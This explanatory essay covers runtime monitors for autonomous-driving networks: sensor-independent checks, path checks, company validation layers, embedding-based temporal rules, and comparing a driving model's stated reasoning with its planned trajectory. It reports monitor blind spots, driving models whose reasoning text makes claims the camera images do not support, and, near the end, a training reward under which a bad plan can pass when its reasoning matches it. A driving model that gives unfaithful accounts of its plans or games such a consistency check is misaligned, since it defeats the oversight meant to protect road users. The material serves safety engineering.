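When the manufacturer retrains the detector, the new version makes different errors, so the recordings of real misses and the 90% figure are out of date. But the braking tests and the geometric analysis of the lidar remain valid, since neither depends on the network.

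## What is left to check against when one network uses all sensors and past frames?

Plausibility checks work best on a detector that processes one frame from one sensor, because earlier frames and other sensors contain evidence the detector hasn't used. Newer networks already use much of that evidence. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) lists robustness across several sensors and an understanding of time among the four core abilities such networks need. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time.

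Suppose that a camera-only detector misses 100 pedestrians, 80 of whom show up clearly in the lidar data. A fused network, which also uses the lidar, finds 70 of those 80. But it has learned to distrust camera detections without lidar support, so it loses 5 pedestrians in dark clothing whom the camera-only detector would have found. A monitor that uses the same lidar then has the following misses to work with:

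| | Camera-only detector | Fused network |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 100 | 35 |
| Of these, caught by the lidar monitor | 80 | 10 |
| Missed by both | 20 | 25 |

The monitor's recall drops from 80% to 29%, mostly because the network has already corrected the errors that lidar reveals. That part of the drop does no harm, but the monitor still raises as many false alarms as before. If there are 100 of them, its precision falls from 44% to 9%. The harm from sharing the lidar is that the network and the monitor both miss 5 more pedestrians, because the network now repeats some of the lidar's own errors.

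Using past frames causes a similar problem. The network can keep reporting a car through a short gap, much as a coasting tracker does, so fewer errors are left for the flicker rule to catch. The remaining errors are more likely to be persistent.

An end-to-end driving network, which turns sensor data directly into a planned path, may not output objects. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, output a trajectory of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds and a short text explaining the manoeuvre. If the trajectory passes safely to the left of a parked car, a monitor can't determine whether the network detected the car or was only following the lane.

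### Holding a sensor back

Engineers can train the network without one of the sensors and reserve that sensor for the monitor. The sensor's hardware, calibration and measurements then remain independent of the network. The monitor can also build its own tracks from this sensor, which gives it a history that the network hasn't used.

The drawback is a less accurate network. In the example, it misses 100 pedestrians instead of 35. The monitor catches most of the additional misses, but it has to intervene 80 times instead of 10, and braking after an alarm is usually rougher than following a plan that allowed for the pedestrian from the start. The vehicle also becomes much more dangerous if the monitor fails.

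Some networks still leave sensors unused. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the company's largest open driving model takes camera video, text and the vehicle's own past motion as inputs, so radar and lidar remain available for a check. Developers are meant to train smaller models from it for use in cars, however, and they could add other sensors. NVIDIA (2026) also lists 306,152 published driving clips, 97% with lidar and 53% with radar. Researchers could test a check by running a model on the camera video and counting how often its plans conflict with the lidar data.

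### Reusing the raw returns

Engineers who don't want to withhold a sensor from the network can send its raw returns to both the network and a simple algorithm, such as an occupancy grid. The network keeps its full accuracy, and the algorithm interprets the data independently, but both rely on the same measurements.

The 2022 lidar monitor of Buerkle and colleagues cut PointPillars' misses from 90 to 4 using the same lidar as the network, so a monitor can be useful without a separate sensor. But PointPillars did not use camera images. A network that combined lidar and camera data would probably leave fewer misses of this kind for the monitor to find.

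The simple algorithm also can't use everything the network has learned. A camera image may show that a cluster of returns is exhaust vapour, so a fused network can correctly ignore it. The grid still treats it as an obstacle. As networks improve, the monitor will be wrong in a growing share of its disagreements with them.

### Adding an object list

An end-to-end network can also output objects, which the monitor can compare with radar or lidar returns. Waymo's network passes embeddings (lists of numbers) between its parts, but it also outputs objects and road elements. Waymo says one purpose of these outputs is safety validation during driving.

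This probably doesn't reduce driving performance much, because the planner can still use the embeddings, but it requires labelled objects for training and some extra computing time.

The object list adds no independent evidence, since it comes from the same sensors and largely the same calculations as the trajectory. It also doesn't show which information determined the trajectory. If the list contains a pedestrian and the planned path runs through her, the monitor can detect the conflict. If the list omits her but the path goes around her, the alarm is justified but the vehicle doesn't need to brake. If the network has missed her completely, the list and the path agree, and only the raw sensor returns can reveal the error.

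### Checking the planned path

A monitor can also check whether the planned path is free without identifying objects. It places the vehicle's outline at each planned position and looks for occupied grid cells inside it. If the monitor's sensor returns and algorithm are separate from the network, this check is as independent as a check on an object list, and it also covers planning errors.

Moving obstacles complicate checking a vehicle's path against the current grid. If the vehicle follows a car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 15 metres, its path reaches the car's present position after one second, by which time the car has moved on. A monitor that used only the current grid would raise an alarm whenever the vehicle followed another car. The monitor therefore has to predict how obstacles will move, or check only whether the vehicle could still stop in time.

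*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) used a crude geometric check as a baseline and found that it produced many false alarms. The check raised an alarm if another road user was inside the region that the vehicle could reach within two seconds. At 15 metres per second, that region is 30 metres long and extends up to 6 metres to each side, so it includes the neighbouring lanes. The check flagged 4 of 9 unsafe plans and 33 of 91 safe ones. It didn't use the planned path, which would have narrowed the region considerably. Argus, a 2025 monitor, compares an end-to-end planner's trajectory with the predicted motion of other road users and can hand over to a fallback controller. Yu and colleagues couldn't include it in their comparison because their simulator doesn't supply all the information it needs.

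The check restricts what the vehicle may do, though it doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. When the network correctly plans to drive through steam or under a low branch, the vehicle still has to stop if the monitor counts these as obstacles. Lidar range also limits the check. At 20 metres per second, a plan of 6.4 seconds covers 128 metres, but the geometric method of Bansal and colleagues is guaranteed to detect an adult only within about 47 metres. The monitor can therefore reliably check little more than the first two seconds of the plan.

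A planned path can be free of obstacles and still be wrong. If the network overlooks a red light and the junction ahead is empty, no lidar return conflicts with the plan.

### What the companies describe

Waymo has a separate validation layer in the vehicle that checks every planned trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as independent and "AI-based". It tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if a plan risks a collision. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its competitors build such systems, but it is still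 plausible.

It is unclear how independent the layer is, since Waymo doesn't state which sensor data it uses. In Waymo's 2025 description, the part of the network that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on these signals, part of its evidence comes from the network it checks. A check for traffic laws also needs the colour of the traffic light, which only a camera can supply. Because the layer contains learned components, a reviewer can't trace its decisions line by line.

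Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This figure is for the whole vehicle, so it doesn't show how often the validation layer stopped a dangerous plan or rejected a safe one.

NVIDIA pairs two complete sets of driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end system alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", which is meant to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA also describes a layer of rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that developers can combine with end-to-end models.

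The decision to switch between the two systems matters as much as the systems themselves. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low. He didn't specify how the evaluator measures confidence. If it uses the end-to-end network's own confidence score, it will miss errors the network makes with high confidence. Comparing the network's output with the classical system's view of the road could reveal some of those errors.

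Outside organisations have assessed parts of this design. Kani reports that the CLA had the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, tested in 2025. That score covers crash protection as well as driver assistance. TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. None of these results shows what share of the end-to-end system's errors the classical system catches, or how many unnecessary switches occur.

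Mobileye has long promoted a design it calls True Redundancy, in which one channel uses only cameras and another uses only radar and lidar, much as in Weast's 2020 proposal. Because the channels share no sensors, they provide more independent evidence than a validation layer that uses the same sensors as the network. Mobileye doesn't appear to have published a measurement of how often the two channels fail together.

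### Temporal rules without objects

If a network doesn't output objects, a monitor can apply temporal rules to its embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues developed Embedding Temporal Logic for this purpose in May 2026. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot gripper that isn't holding anything, and a network converts them into embeddings. The monitor measures the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding and treats the situation as present if that distance is below a threshold.

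In one example, the gripper must stay empty, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, in which the gripper has grasped the object.

Kapoor and colleagues report most results as F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R).

The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. A monitor with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1 scores 0.18.

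In a simple simulation of a vehicle driving towards a goal, the threshold with the best F1 gave a precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.83. A more cautious threshold raised recall to 0.93 but lowered precision to 0.79. The researchers set the threshold from test runs so that a chosen share of similar runs should stay within it. This guarantee only holds if new runs resemble the test runs, which is hard to ensure on public roads.

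On three simulated tasks with robot arms, the monitor's average F1 was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two existing methods. Its F1 ranged from 0.593 for sorting blocks to 0.961 for picking up and placing an object. On recordings of real robots, its F1 was 0.813, and it identified the correct order of steps in four of five episodes. A small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, scored 0.390 on the same recordings.

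Kapoor and colleagues haven't tested the method in road traffic, where important differences between images can be tiny. In a high-definition image from a camera with a 120-degree view, an adult 50 metres away is about 20 pixels tall. An embedding of the whole image may be almost the same with or without that person. Similarly, the one failure on the real recordings happened because the embeddings of different steps overlapped.

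The monitor's independence depends on where its embeddings come from. If they come from the driving network, the monitor can't detect what that network failed to represent. Using a separately trained network avoids this, but both networks still rely on the same camera.

### Comparing a model's reasoning with its trajectory

Yu and colleagues tested whether a driving model's text output can be used to detect a bad trajectory. They used 150 plans from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Each plan contained a reason for a manoeuvre and a trajectory that was supposed to carry it out.

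People first judged the reasoning without looking at the trajectory. They found 50 of the 150 texts unreliable, and 43 of these made claims that the camera images didn't support, such as saying a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasoning about following another vehicle was reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasoning about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42.

Yu and colleagues then tested their monitors on the 100 plans with reliable reasoning. In 26 of these, the trajectory didn't match the text. Most of the monitors used a language model to compare the two, and the best ones also received the lane's position from a detailed map. In one case, the text described a move to the left around a rubbish bin, while the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's initial heading. But the lane curved to the right, and relative to its centre the vehicle had moved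 from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text described.

| Monitor | F1 | Median time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for words and motion | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Lane data, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Lane data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Lane data, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Lane data, Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

The best monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms, for a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.81. If mismatches were rarer on ordinary roads, occurring in only 1% of plans, and the monitor kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would fall to 0.13 and its F1 to about 0.23. At ten plans a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly every two seconds.

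Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds, and of the monitors that use language or decision models, only those with Jev came close to that rate. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 75 metres in the 3.75 seconds that DeepSeek takes.

Inconsistent plans were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than consistent ones (2 of 74). The best monitor flagged all 7, along with 18 safe plans. But before the test, people had removed another 50 plans with unreliable reasoning, which nobody can do for a vehicle on the road. Eight of those plans were unsafe.

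Agreement between the text and the trajectory is weaker evidence than agreement with a separate sensor, because one mistake can produce both outputs. If the model imagines a gap in traffic, it may write that the gap is clear and plan a lane change into it. To see how much this matters, suppose that 1% of plans are wrong and that either check agrees with 95% of the correct plans. A separate sensor agrees with only 5% of the wrong ones. After it agrees, the probability that the plan is wrong is

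0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

If the model's text agrees with 80% of the wrong plans, the same calculation gives 0.84%, only slightly less than the original 1%. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

Training can weaken the evidence further. NVIDIA rewards its models for matching their reasoning to their actions, and reports that this improved consistency by 37% in the first Alpamayo model. The reward may lead to better plans, but a bad plan can also receive it if the reasoning matches.
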